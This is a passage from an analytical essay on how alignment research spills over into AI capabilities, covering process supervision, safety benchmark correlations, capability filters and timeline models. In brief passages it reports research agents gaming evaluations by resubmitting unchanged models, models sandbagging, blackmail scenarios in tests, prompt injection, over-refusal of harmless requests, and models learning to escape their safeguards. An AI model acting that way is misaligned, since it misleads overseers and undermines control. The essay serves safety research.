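Another way to improve feedback is to check how a model reached its answer. Outcome supervision gives a model credit if its final answer is correct, while process supervision gives it feedback on every step. The alignment argument for process supervision is that a model credited only for its final answer can learn to reach it by bad reasoning. An equally good capabilities argument is that a learner does better if it knows where the mistake was.

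*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), an OpenAI paper, compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on only the final answer. Its co-authors included Leike and Sutskever, who later led the Superalignment team. Contractors labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and a reward model learned to predict which steps were correct. A version of GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each new problem, and the reward model chose the one it rated most likely to be correct at every step.

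This system solved 78.2% of a set of difficult competition problems. It also scored 72.9% on recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which GPT-4 could not have seen during pretraining. On the same exams, a reward model trained only on final answers scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%. Because the two reward models had different training data, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with identical data, and process supervision again performed better. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this kind of feedback gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 on a mathematics benchmark.

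An alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up in performance, time or money to make a model aligned. Lightman and colleagues reported a negative tax because the method they thought was safer also performed better. But they tested it only on mathematics, and used it to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. An earlier study of easier, grade-school problems found little difference in final performance.

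Process supervision seems to be a precursor of today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but it is unclear how much it contributed to them. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, cites OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 series, as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step helps both safety and capabilities. It points to a fourfold improvement on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks. But a commenter noted that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents on o1 that it used process supervision. The o1 results show that a model can become better at reasoning and harder to jailbreak at the same time, but not which part of the training was responsible.

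The 2023 result still influences work that has little to do with safety. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) studies when it is worthwhile to give a model more structure for answering financial questions. It uses the 2023 result to justify a program that checks intermediate arithmetic and where citations come from.

### When understanding a model helps to design a better one

Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally. This rarely changes the model they study, but what they learn can help others design a new one.

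One such case began with research led by Catherine Olsson at Anthropic on how Transformers, the standard design for language models, learn from examples in their prompt. Much of this ability seemed to depend on finding an earlier point in the text that resembled the current one and retrieving what came next. Transformers do this through a mechanism called attention, which compares every word with every other word and so requires a lot of computation for long texts. State space models avoid these comparisons by keeping a running summary of the text, but in 2022 they were noticeably worse at language.

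Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the interpretability research to find out why. They tested small models of each kind on two simple tasks closely related to the ones Olsson's team had studied. In one, the model sees a string of symbols and must recall which symbol came after a marker. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering specific items and at comparing different parts of a text. They designed a new one, H3, to do both, and it scored 100% on the same task.

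The improvement also appeared on ordinary text. On perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.9 for one of the older state space models and 20.6 for a Transformer of the same size. A hybrid that kept two layers of attention scored 19.6, better than the Transformer, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster than Transformers.

Interpretability research provided the diagnosis, but Fu and colleagues still had to invent a design that fixed the problem and write fast software for it. One of the two tasks was also older than the interpretability research. The models were small by later standards, with 125 million parameters in the perplexity test and at most 2.7 billion overall. Still, the case shows that published interpretability research can help people build more efficient models. The capability gain would also have been hard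 to predict, because it came from a different team working on a different kind of model.

### Methods that cost performance

Alignment training can also make a model worse. The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong includes extra developer time and computing power in the tax, along with lost performance. InstructGPT required extra time and computing power, and Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF also lowered its scores on reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French to English. As the model learned to please raters, it lost some of what it had learned in pretraining. Mixing more of the pretraining text into the final stage greatly reduced these losses, and raters liked the answers just as much.

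The alignment tax may also shrink as models grow. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 Anthropic finding that RLHF improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Automated research agents usually experiment on small models. The agents in the August 2026 study worked on models below that threshold, so some methods that the evaluator rejected for damaging general skills might be harmless in a larger model.

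Refusal training is of little use to a capabilities team, and it makes a model less useful when the model also refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, a common complaint from users. Removing harmful material from the pretraining data has a similar drawback. Ouyang and colleagues cite one project in which this made a model's output less harmful but also made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

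Robustness, which means behaving well even when the input is unusual or hostile, is less clear-cut. A developer can improve it by training a model on attacks, which takes computing power and staff time and doesn't obviously teach the model anything new. Christiano still expects this kind of training to keep making AI systems more useful, and he may be right. For example, a company can't safely give an agent access to its email if the agent will obey instructions hidden in a message. Fixing this problem, known as prompt injection, would let the company use the agent for work it already had the skill to do.

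Some safety measures slow a model down each time someone uses it. For example, an agent takes a little longer to act if it first thinks through the ethical consequences of its plan. But as one commenter on the 2024 essay pointed out, a developer could use almost the same mechanism to check whether the plan will work. A safety measure can therefore have a small alignment tax when used as intended and still give other people a useful idea for improving capabilities.

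### Should alignment researchers look for methods that pay?

If some safety methods also improve performance, alignment researchers might do well to look for more of them. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that commercial pressure towards more capable AI is now too strong to resist. Developers may therefore skip a safety method that reduces performance, but they will adopt one that makes their models better, even if they care little about safety. The essay's main example is RLHF, which all the leading laboratories adopted because they needed it to compete. The ideal method would remove the danger and improve capabilities so much that every developer would have to use it.

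*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that companies respond to the costs and benefits they know about, so a researcher who discovers a profitable safety method can change companies' behaviour without having to persuade them to make a sacrifice.

Many alignment researchers seem comfortable with some overlap. In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded researchers, reported in the 2024 essay, about 70% disagreed that people should not do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities than they turned out to be. But we can't tell whether the respondents are right by surveying people who already do this work.

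The main objection is that a method can improve both safety and performance without making safe systems easier to build relative to dangerous ones. Suppose a new kind of feedback makes every model 10% more capable and also makes today's chatbots more honest. A developer that builds a powerful model while ignoring the harder safety problems also gets the 10% gain. Its dangerous model arrives sooner, and a safe one may still be as far behind as before.

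The essay accepts that not every capability gain from alignment research is good. It supports only methods whose safety and performance benefits a developer can't separate. RLHF is a poor example, because a developer could tell raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, and the method would work just as well. Another commenter argued that RLHF also hides alignment failures, because it trains a model to avoid behaviour that people can recognise as bad. If so, it makes products look safer than they are and gives developers a reason to build more of them.

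Nielsen points out that companies already pay for safety that makes their products better, so he thinks people outside them should work on what the market neglects, such as governance and defences against dangerous technologies. This also weakens the adoption argument, because the more profitable a safety method is, the more likely a company would have found it anyway. An alignment researcher who finds it first brings forward the safety benefit and the capability gain by the same amount of time.

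Adoption still matters, because a safety method protects no one unless someone uses it. When two methods are equally good for safety, this is a reason to choose the one that's easier to adopt, but it doesn't show that a capability gain is a benefit in itself.

### Which kinds of alignment work spill over most?

The most direct spillovers come from research on training signals, which includes RLHF, process supervision and weak-to-strong supervision. Developers want better feedback for their models, and a method for providing it usually works for many tasks. Research on supervising systems smarter than people also belongs in this group. If it succeeds, developers will be able to train models on work that nobody can currently grade.

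Reliability work, such as making a model honest or resistant to hidden instructions, may add little to what the model can do in a test, but customers will trust it with more. The effect appears in revenue and investment, as the argument over ChatGPT illustrates, and is harder to measure than a benchmark score.

Of the alignment methods, interpretability has the least predictable effect on capabilities. Most interpretability research probably has no effect, but a single finding can help someone design a better model, and the researchers who made the finding may not foresee that use. Refusal training increases capabilities the least, because its purpose is to stop a model from using abilities it already has.

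This ranking is based on a handful of cases, most of which are well known because the method worked. Alignment methods that never helped capabilities attract less attention, so the rate of spillover is probably lower than these cases suggest. Automation could raise that rate because agents need a score they can improve quickly, and often the easiest one to measure is how well a model performs a task with known answers, as Anthropic did in April.

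## Can the capability gain from an alignment result be measured?

Researchers can measure part of the capability gain by testing a model before and after alignment training, then converting any improvement into the extra computing power that would have produced it. It is much harder to measure what the same method would do for a larger model, or for other people who build on the idea.

The best-known study of how safety and capabilities overlap looked at benchmarks rather than methods, but it is still useful here because automated researchers work towards whatever score they are given.

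### Safety benchmarks that track capabilities

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. If larger models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as a safety achievement. Ren and colleagues looked for benchmarks that allow this in three steps:

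1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. The scores form a matrix, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that every benchmark had the same spread.
2. They calculated the matrix's first principal component (PC₁), which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's result on this combination is its capabilities score.
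3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is identical, 0% if there is no relation and −100% if the order is reversed.

In symbols:

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

capabilities correlation = Spearman correlation, across models, between the capabilities score and the safety score

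One score can summarize 12 benchmarks because a model that is good at one tends to be good at the others. The first principal component captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The safety benchmarks gave very different results. In this table a higher safety score always means safer behaviour:

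| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation, as graded by an AI model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Which of two answers users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
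| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Not giving in to a user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, MT-Bench, which developers used as an alignment test, was as good a measure of capabilities as most capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem. They called correlations below 40% low, which is sensible because with 26 models, one below about 39% can't be distinguished statistically from zero.

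The WMDP figure is negative because dangerous knowledge lowers a model's score, so a model that knows more biology will nearly always do worse. The negative figure for sycophancy is more informative, because nothing in the test requires more capable models to be more sycophantic.

Sometimes the result depends on the scoring formula. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of two terms, one for calibration and one that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A developer can therefore improve the score by making the model more accurate, without improving its calibration.

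### Do the correlations hold for newer models?

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, so they are mainly of historical interest. Wang, Han and colleagues came closest to repeating the exercise in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). They ran four AI agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capabilities with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They report correlations as decimals, so 0.76 means 76%.

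They also found that the correlation depends on the scoring formula. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. When Wang and colleagues counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16. It had been 0.85 in an earlier test of only nine models, which is a reason to distrust correlations from small groups of models.

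Another of their tests put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. In an initial set of 21 models, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Across 40 models the correlation was only −0.16, but there isn't enough data to tell whether the relationship really weakened. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests that safety depends partly on choices developers make separately from capabilities, though the study couldn't test that directly.

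Other recent benchmarks disagree about the direction:

- On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate a computer plan safely over many steps, more capable models were generally safer. The comparison leaves out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task.
- *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined agents are to behave dangerously, in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Its correlation between capability and safety was only about 0.10.
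- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 to the capability score and lowered the score for avoiding harm by 0.09.

The correlation between Chatbot Arena and general capabilities looks stronger now than it did in 2024. *Frontier Lag* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.918 across 53 models between Chatbot Arena and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks into one score. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.621, although they used other models and a different capabilities score. *PropensityBench* uses the Arena ranking as its measure of capability.

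Newer work has also found that safety is harder than capability to reduce to one number. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that capability benchmarks with the same label rank models consistently, while safety benchmarks with the same label often don't.

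This makes the standard of differential progress hard to apply. A researcher can put a rough number on capabilities but has no equally good number for safety. Someone would have to decide how to weigh truthfulness against refusals before saying whether safety or capabilities had risen more.

### A benchmark is not a method

To screen an alignment method for capability gains, a researcher needs to know how applying it changes a single model when everything else stays the same. Even perfect correlations would not show this, because they are calculated across many models that differ in size, data and training.

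A benchmark's correlation with capabilities can easily differ from a particular method's effect on them. ETHICS has a high correlation with capabilities because larger models know more about everything, including ethics. But someone could raise a small model's ETHICS score by training it on moral dilemmas, without improving its mathematics. Sycophancy has a negative correlation, yet a method that reduced it by teaching the model to check its facts might make the model better at research. A rank correlation also can't distinguish a trivial gain from a large one, because it uses only the order of the scores.

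The correlations are more useful for choosing what automated researchers should work on. An agent whose target is a benchmark that mostly measures capabilities can succeed by improving the model in general, but it has to find another way to reduce something like sycophancy. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the code and data from *Safetywashing* to choose safety benchmarks in this way. The correlations can also identify problems that larger models will probably solve without help, which are a poor use of alignment researchers' time.

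Ren and colleagues considered the alternative of comparing methods on the same model. They thought a norm of doing this would be too weak to prevent safetywashing, because people ignore it once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on recognizing corrupted images, for example, early metrics controlled for capabilities, but later work moved away from them. This is a good reason not to rely on a norm, but measuring one method's effect still requires holding the model constant.

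### The capability filter

Chen and colleagues already made such a comparison for every method they scored in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers. They wanted to stop agents from fixing an alignment failure by ruining the model, so their evaluator tested each trained model on the same questions from three capability benchmarks: 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer.

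The evaluator calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score, meaning a range that allows for the luck of which questions were in the sample. It then rejected a method if, on any of the three benchmarks:

top of the interval after training < bottom of the interval before training

Chen and colleagues calculate that this rule catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The IFEval score fell for all ten methods they reported, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 points, yet all ten passed. They say the filter rules out a collapse in capabilities but does not prove that capabilities are unchanged.

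It also lets through a gain of any size. A method that eliminated sycophancy and doubled a model's mathematics score would pass, and the study's software would not flag it. That was reasonable for Anthropic's purpose, which was to avoid damage. The published results show no sign of a large spillover. MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten methods and GSM8K scores for seven, but the tests were too small to distinguish modest gains from noise.

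A two-sided version would add one more comparison and flag a method if:

bottom of the interval after training > top of the interval before training

This needs no new experiments, because the evaluator has already collected both scores. But on its own, it would be as insensitive to gains as the existing filter is to losses. A model that answered 70% of the 200 mathematics problems correctly before training would have to reach about 82% afterwards to be flagged. OpenAI's step-by-step feedback, one of the clearest spillovers on record, beat feedback on final answers by about eight points on a mathematics benchmark, and a gain of that size would not have been flagged.

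A researcher can detect smaller gains by looking only at the questions where the two versions of the model get different results. If training changes the result on a fifth of the questions, this paired comparison can detect a gain of about six percentage points with 200 questions and about two with 2,000. MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, so the main constraint for that benchmark is computing time.

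A more sensitive test will also produce more false alarms. If none of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed had any effect on capabilities, a test with the usual 5% error rate would still show around 120 gains across the three benchmarks. Researchers would need to repeat the test on fresh questions before taking any of these gains seriously.

### Expressing a gain as computing power

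A four-point gain may be trivial on one benchmark and a breakthrough on another. The compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts both in the same unit. To calculate it, a researcher measures the score of a model trained with computing power C, both with and without the new method, then estimates C′, the computing power the model would have needed to reach the higher score without the method.

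compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Suppose that each doubling of training compute adds two points to a model's score on a science test, and that an alignment method adds four points. Two doublings would also add four points, so the method is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, and its compute-equivalent gain is 4. If each doubling added only one point, the same four points would take four doublings, and the gain would be 16.

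The estimate of about 8 for step-by-step feedback in mathematics comes from the same reasoning. A model pretrained with roughly 200 times more compute scored 20 points higher, and the feedback added 8 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues used other people's published results, but a developer can measure the gain directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer does this for changes to pretraining. The team trains a "ladder" of increasingly large models without the change and fits a curve relating compute to performance. It then trains models with the change and uses the curve to find how much compute the original recipe would have needed to perform as well. The team accepts a change only if the gain is reliable across model sizes and the change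 doesn't make training unstable or worsen other test results.

An alignment team could do much the same with a family of open-weight models in several sizes. It would have to use capability benchmarks, because the calculation fails on many safety benchmarks. For instance, more compute tends to make models more sycophantic, so no amount of extra compute would match a method that reduces sycophancy, and the compute-equivalent gain would be infinite. Davidson and colleagues warn about a milder version of this problem, in which the gain is high only because extra compute doesn't help much on that test. They calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of methods on a mathematics benchmark, which they considered implausible.

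The gain also applies only to the skill tested. Extra pretraining compute improves a model at almost everything, whereas teaching it to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 4 on a science test therefore improves a model less overall than quadrupling its pretraining compute would.

### What a test on a small model can miss

Automated researchers usually work on small models, and a method's effect may change with size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute various past inventions had saved. Most saved about the same proportion at every size tested. The exception was the most important invention, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer. It cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at a low level of performance and 29 at a higher one.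 By extrapolation, they estimate a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels and several hundred at 2023 levels.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the later figures are uncertain. But the pattern is worrying for a screen, because a small test may underestimate the inventions that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even make small models worse and large ones better. RLHF had this effect in Anthropic's 2022 results.

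Testing at several model sizes reduces the problem but takes more compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that checking an invention at scale may take much more compute than finding it, and that only some of the papers it catalogues ran such checks. If agents produced a hundred methods a day, there would be enough compute to check only the most promising ones this way.

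The tests also cover few skills. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and that their methods may harm capabilities they didn't measure. The methods may also improve them. The most important capabilities for a reader worried about AI speeding up its own development are coding, planning and running experiments over many hours, which are slow and expensive to test. Compute-equivalent gain is also less useful for these capabilities, because a bare language model can't do many of the tasks that an agent can, however much compute goes into training it, so there is no model to compare the agent with.

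Some methods help only in combination with others. For example, a program that picks the best of many solutions shows no gain when tested with a model that writes only one. Multiplying the gains of separate methods can instead overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements would have given a 21.7-fold gain if their effects multiplied, but together they gave a 7.9-fold gain. The estimate of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT is probably too high, because it multiplies a factor of 30 for imitating good answers by 130 for RLHF, and because it relies on raters' preferences, which are exactly what the training aimed to improve.

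Some capability gains also appear only after a result has been tested, so no test at the time can measure them. Most interpretability research leaves the model unchanged, so its measured gain is zero. Anthropic's work on how Transformers learn from examples left the model unchanged, but another team later used it to design a more efficient one. OpenAI was researching RLHF by 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A test of the early versions could have shown that they worked, but not that they would help sell chatbots to the public.

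### Who reports the number

Davidson and colleagues worried that researchers choose benchmarks that make their methods look good, which inflates the compute-equivalent gain. If a high number led to delay or extra review, alignment researchers would instead have an incentive to keep it low. They could do so in ways that look legitimate, such as testing on a small model or choosing a benchmark on which the model already scores close to 100%.

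A team that wanted to report a small capability gain could also choose a convenient baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a more efficient design called a mixture of experts. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Both figures are correct, so the team could compare its method with the most similar existing one and report only the difference.

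A rule that flags only statistically significant capability gains would give teams an incentive to run small tests, because using fewer test questions widens the confidence interval and makes a gain less likely to be flagged. One remedy is to require teams to show that the top of the interval is below some limit, so that an imprecise test counts against the method.

The agents doing the research might learn to exploit the rules too. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts, and in most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. An agent that lost points for capability gains could likewise resubmit a model until random variation in the scores hid the gain.

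The trained model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a check borrowed from school exams, which looks for models that fail easy questions while passing hard ones. When they instructed models to distort their answers on only some of the questions, the check caught at least 80% of the cases while wrongly flagging 10% of honest models. They used a safety benchmark, but the same statistics apply to capability tests. A model that did slightly worse on everything would look like an honest, weaker model, and an evaluator could catch it only by comparing it with its own earlier results. After alignment training, that comparison is ambiguous because a lower score could also be a real side effect of the method.

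## How much acceleration would be acceptable?

Alignment research that speeds up capabilities can still make people safer if it reduces the time needed to solve alignment by more than it reduces the time available. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this limit.

Suppose researchers need 30 months to learn how to align a dangerously capable AI system, and developers will build such a system in 24. Alignment will be six months late. A programme of automated research would cut the 30 months to 18, but its spillovers would bring the dangerous system forward by x months. Then:

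months by which alignment is late = 18 − (24 − x) = x − 6

The programme improves on the original six months if x is below 12, but alignment is ready in time only if x is 6 or less.

| Spillover (x) | Dangerous system arrives | Alignment is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Month 22 | Month 18 | 4 months early |
| 6 months | Month 18 | Month 18 | Just in time |
| 9 months | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months late, but better than no programme |
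| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months late, the same as no programme |
| 15 months | Month 9 | Month 18 | 9 months late, worse than no programme |

In the last row, the programme achieves everything its researchers hoped for on alignment, but people are still less safe than if it had never run.

### Which assumptions matter

The 12-month saving may be too high. Some alignment work has to happen in sequence because researchers can't start on one problem until they understand the one before it, and extra agents don't speed this up much. If 20 of the 30 months of work are sequential, and agents do the other ten months' work ten times faster, alignment takes 21 months and finishes in time only if x is 3 or less. Human checking also adds to the part that agents can't speed up. The Decoder reported that code review by people has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

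The model also leaves out uncertainty about dates. Suppose the programme has an even chance of saving 12 months or nothing, and brings the dangerous system forward by four months either way. Alignment would then be two months early if the programme works and ten months late if it fails. Whether this gamble is worth taking depends on whether anyone could hold back the dangerous system. If nobody can, the six-month delay expected without the programme is already too long, and the programme gives an even chance of having alignment in time. But if governments could enforce an eight-month pause, they could cover the six-month delay without the programme, and running it would create an even chance of a ten-month delay, which they couldn't cover.

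Other preparations need time too. Suppose a government needs 20 months to set up a regulator, and x is 5. Alignment is ready in month 18 and the dangerous system arrives in month 19, a month before the regulator is ready. People who campaign for a pause, or develop the technology to verify one, also lose x months, and better AI may not speed up their work enough to make up for the lost time.

Finally, the model assumes that researchers can tell when alignment is ready. If agents produce convincing but flawed safety assessments, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, month 18 may only be when people believe it is ready. A developer that acted on this belief would be in more danger than one that knew it was six months behind.

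### How large is the spillover likely to be?

Carlsmith argues that safety work adds little to capabilities at the margin, which amounts to claiming that x is small. One rough check is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

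Suppose, very pessimistically, that safety work helps capabilities as much as capabilities work does, and that progress is proportional to resources. The capabilities effort would then effectively have 100 units of resources instead of 94, and a 24-month wait would shrink to about 22.6 months, so x would be about 1.4, well below 6.

This calculation supports Carlsmith, but only for everyday contributions. It can't account for a single discovery with a large effect, which is what critics think RLHF was. It also relies on one week at one company, and on what that company counts as safety.

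A much larger programme could have a larger spillover, but its overall effect on capabilities depends on where the resources come from. If a developer raises the safety share from 6% to 30% by taking compute away from capabilities, and safety work is a fifth as useful for capabilities as work aimed at them, then by the same arithmetic the dangerous system arrives about six months later than it otherwise would, unless a competitor builds it first. A programme that adds new money and chips has no such delay to offset its spillover.

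The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* asks for a higher standard of proof from anyone who says alignment requires advancing capabilities. Commercial incentives already favour capabilities, and the few alignment researchers have little time to find the flaws in such arguments. The harms are also easy to miss because they come later.

The essay applies this standard to the claim that a piece of capabilities work will happen soon anyway, and to the argument that developers should use up "overhangs" (unused potential that could later cause a sudden jump). Christiano's defence of RLHF relied partly on both.

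A higher standard seems reasonable, but it can't settle individual cases. Critics who have to show only that x is above zero can reject almost any useful research. If a programme's proposers have to estimate both x and the months they expect to save, others can at least check their reasoning.

### Outpacing capabilities or restraining them

Carlsmith doesn't think making alignment research faster is enough. The safety feedback loop can stay ahead of the capability loop by outpacing it, which in the model means shortening the 30 months, or by restraining it, which means lengthening the 24 months.

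Besides alignment research, Carlsmith suggests using AI to strengthen cybersecurity, watch for AI systems acting outside human control, and develop ways to verify that other countries are keeping an agreement to slow down. A programme that included some of this work could accelerate capabilities and still delay the arrival of a dangerous system overall.

He also discusses when to slow down. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to make a radical difference to safety but can't take over, given people's precautions. If developers can manage only a short pause, it may be most useful then. If agents did alignment research four times as fast as people, a three-month pause would allow as much research as people could do in a year.

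Carlsmith acknowledges that the sweet spot may not exist, or may last too briefly to be useful. He also recognises that an early pause might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have had practice, and that people have good reason to doubt a developer that races towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

Some people reject the plan altogether because they think AI systems will be unhelpful or unsafe as alignment researchers until people have made radical progress themselves. Carlsmith attributes a strong version of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about alignment. They think this progress will need people with enhanced abilities, and probably a long global pause while others work out how to enhance them. If they are right, the automated programme saves no time in the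 model, so any spillover is too much. Carlsmith thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI help without a serious attempt.

Support for slowing down now extends to people who run the research. OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown on the day the company published its figures on how much its researchers use agents (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). If other developers agreed, a moderate spillover would matter less, because they could hold back the dangerous system for longer.

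### Speeding up some capabilities on purpose

Some alignment researchers would deliberately improve certain capabilities. Agents are bad at research whose answers are hard to check, and alignment involves a lot of it. A model that was better at philosophy or strategy might shorten the 30 months considerably while hardly affecting the 24 months.

One objection is that capabilities research has the same bottleneck, since choosing a promising research direction or inventing a new model design also takes judgment that can't be checked quickly. Methods can also spread to new uses. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and it helped inspire today's reasoning models.

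Supporters reply that they can often avoid inventing a general method. A speaker of a rare language could write training material that makes a model much better at that language without making it better at mathematics, and philosophers might do something similar for philosophy. Developers can also use automatic checks to train models for mathematics and coding, so they have less use for a way to grade philosophical arguments.

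This is a fair reply for narrow skills such as moral philosophy. It is weaker for "good judgment", which would be useful in almost any research. Supporters also need to explain why developers, who have supposedly already found everything that would help with capabilities, have neglected a skill that outsiders could easily improve. The skill may have little commercial value, but then it can't be the same general judgment that capabilities researchers need.

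Another objection is that lack of trust in models may hold up alignment more than their lack of skill does. A model that is excellent at philosophy but tells researchers what they want to hear still can't take over their work. In that case, it would be better to make the model honest first.

Tests of AI research skill would miss another danger. A project might teach models to find flaws in the safeguards that contain them, which would help researchers repair the safeguards but could also help a model escape. Developers have less reason to train this skill than coding, so a small project could cause models to gain it much sooner.

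### How much AI speeds up research now

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. AI might do a large share of the work without speeding up progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

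METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at speed directly. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the findings:

- Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.
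- Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR's tentative estimate is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.
- METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So even a study of acceleration can help other developers move faster, and redacting it to prevent this makes it less useful to the public.

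The 80% figure is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After allowing for that, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He uses a formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about an earlier model:

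software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same compute, five times as much labour gives about 2.4 times as much software progress. The formula treats extra compute as a separate cause, although Anthropic may have bought some of that compute because AI had made it more useful. Tadepalli points out that if research compute is responsible for much of the speed-up, the case for regulations that restrict it is stronger.

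Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, because software is only one source of progress and labour is only one input to software. Redwood Research guessed that the increase would have to be about fivefold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now that the easiest ideas have gone. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its study, notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but this agreement is weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey because of its sample size and framing, and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

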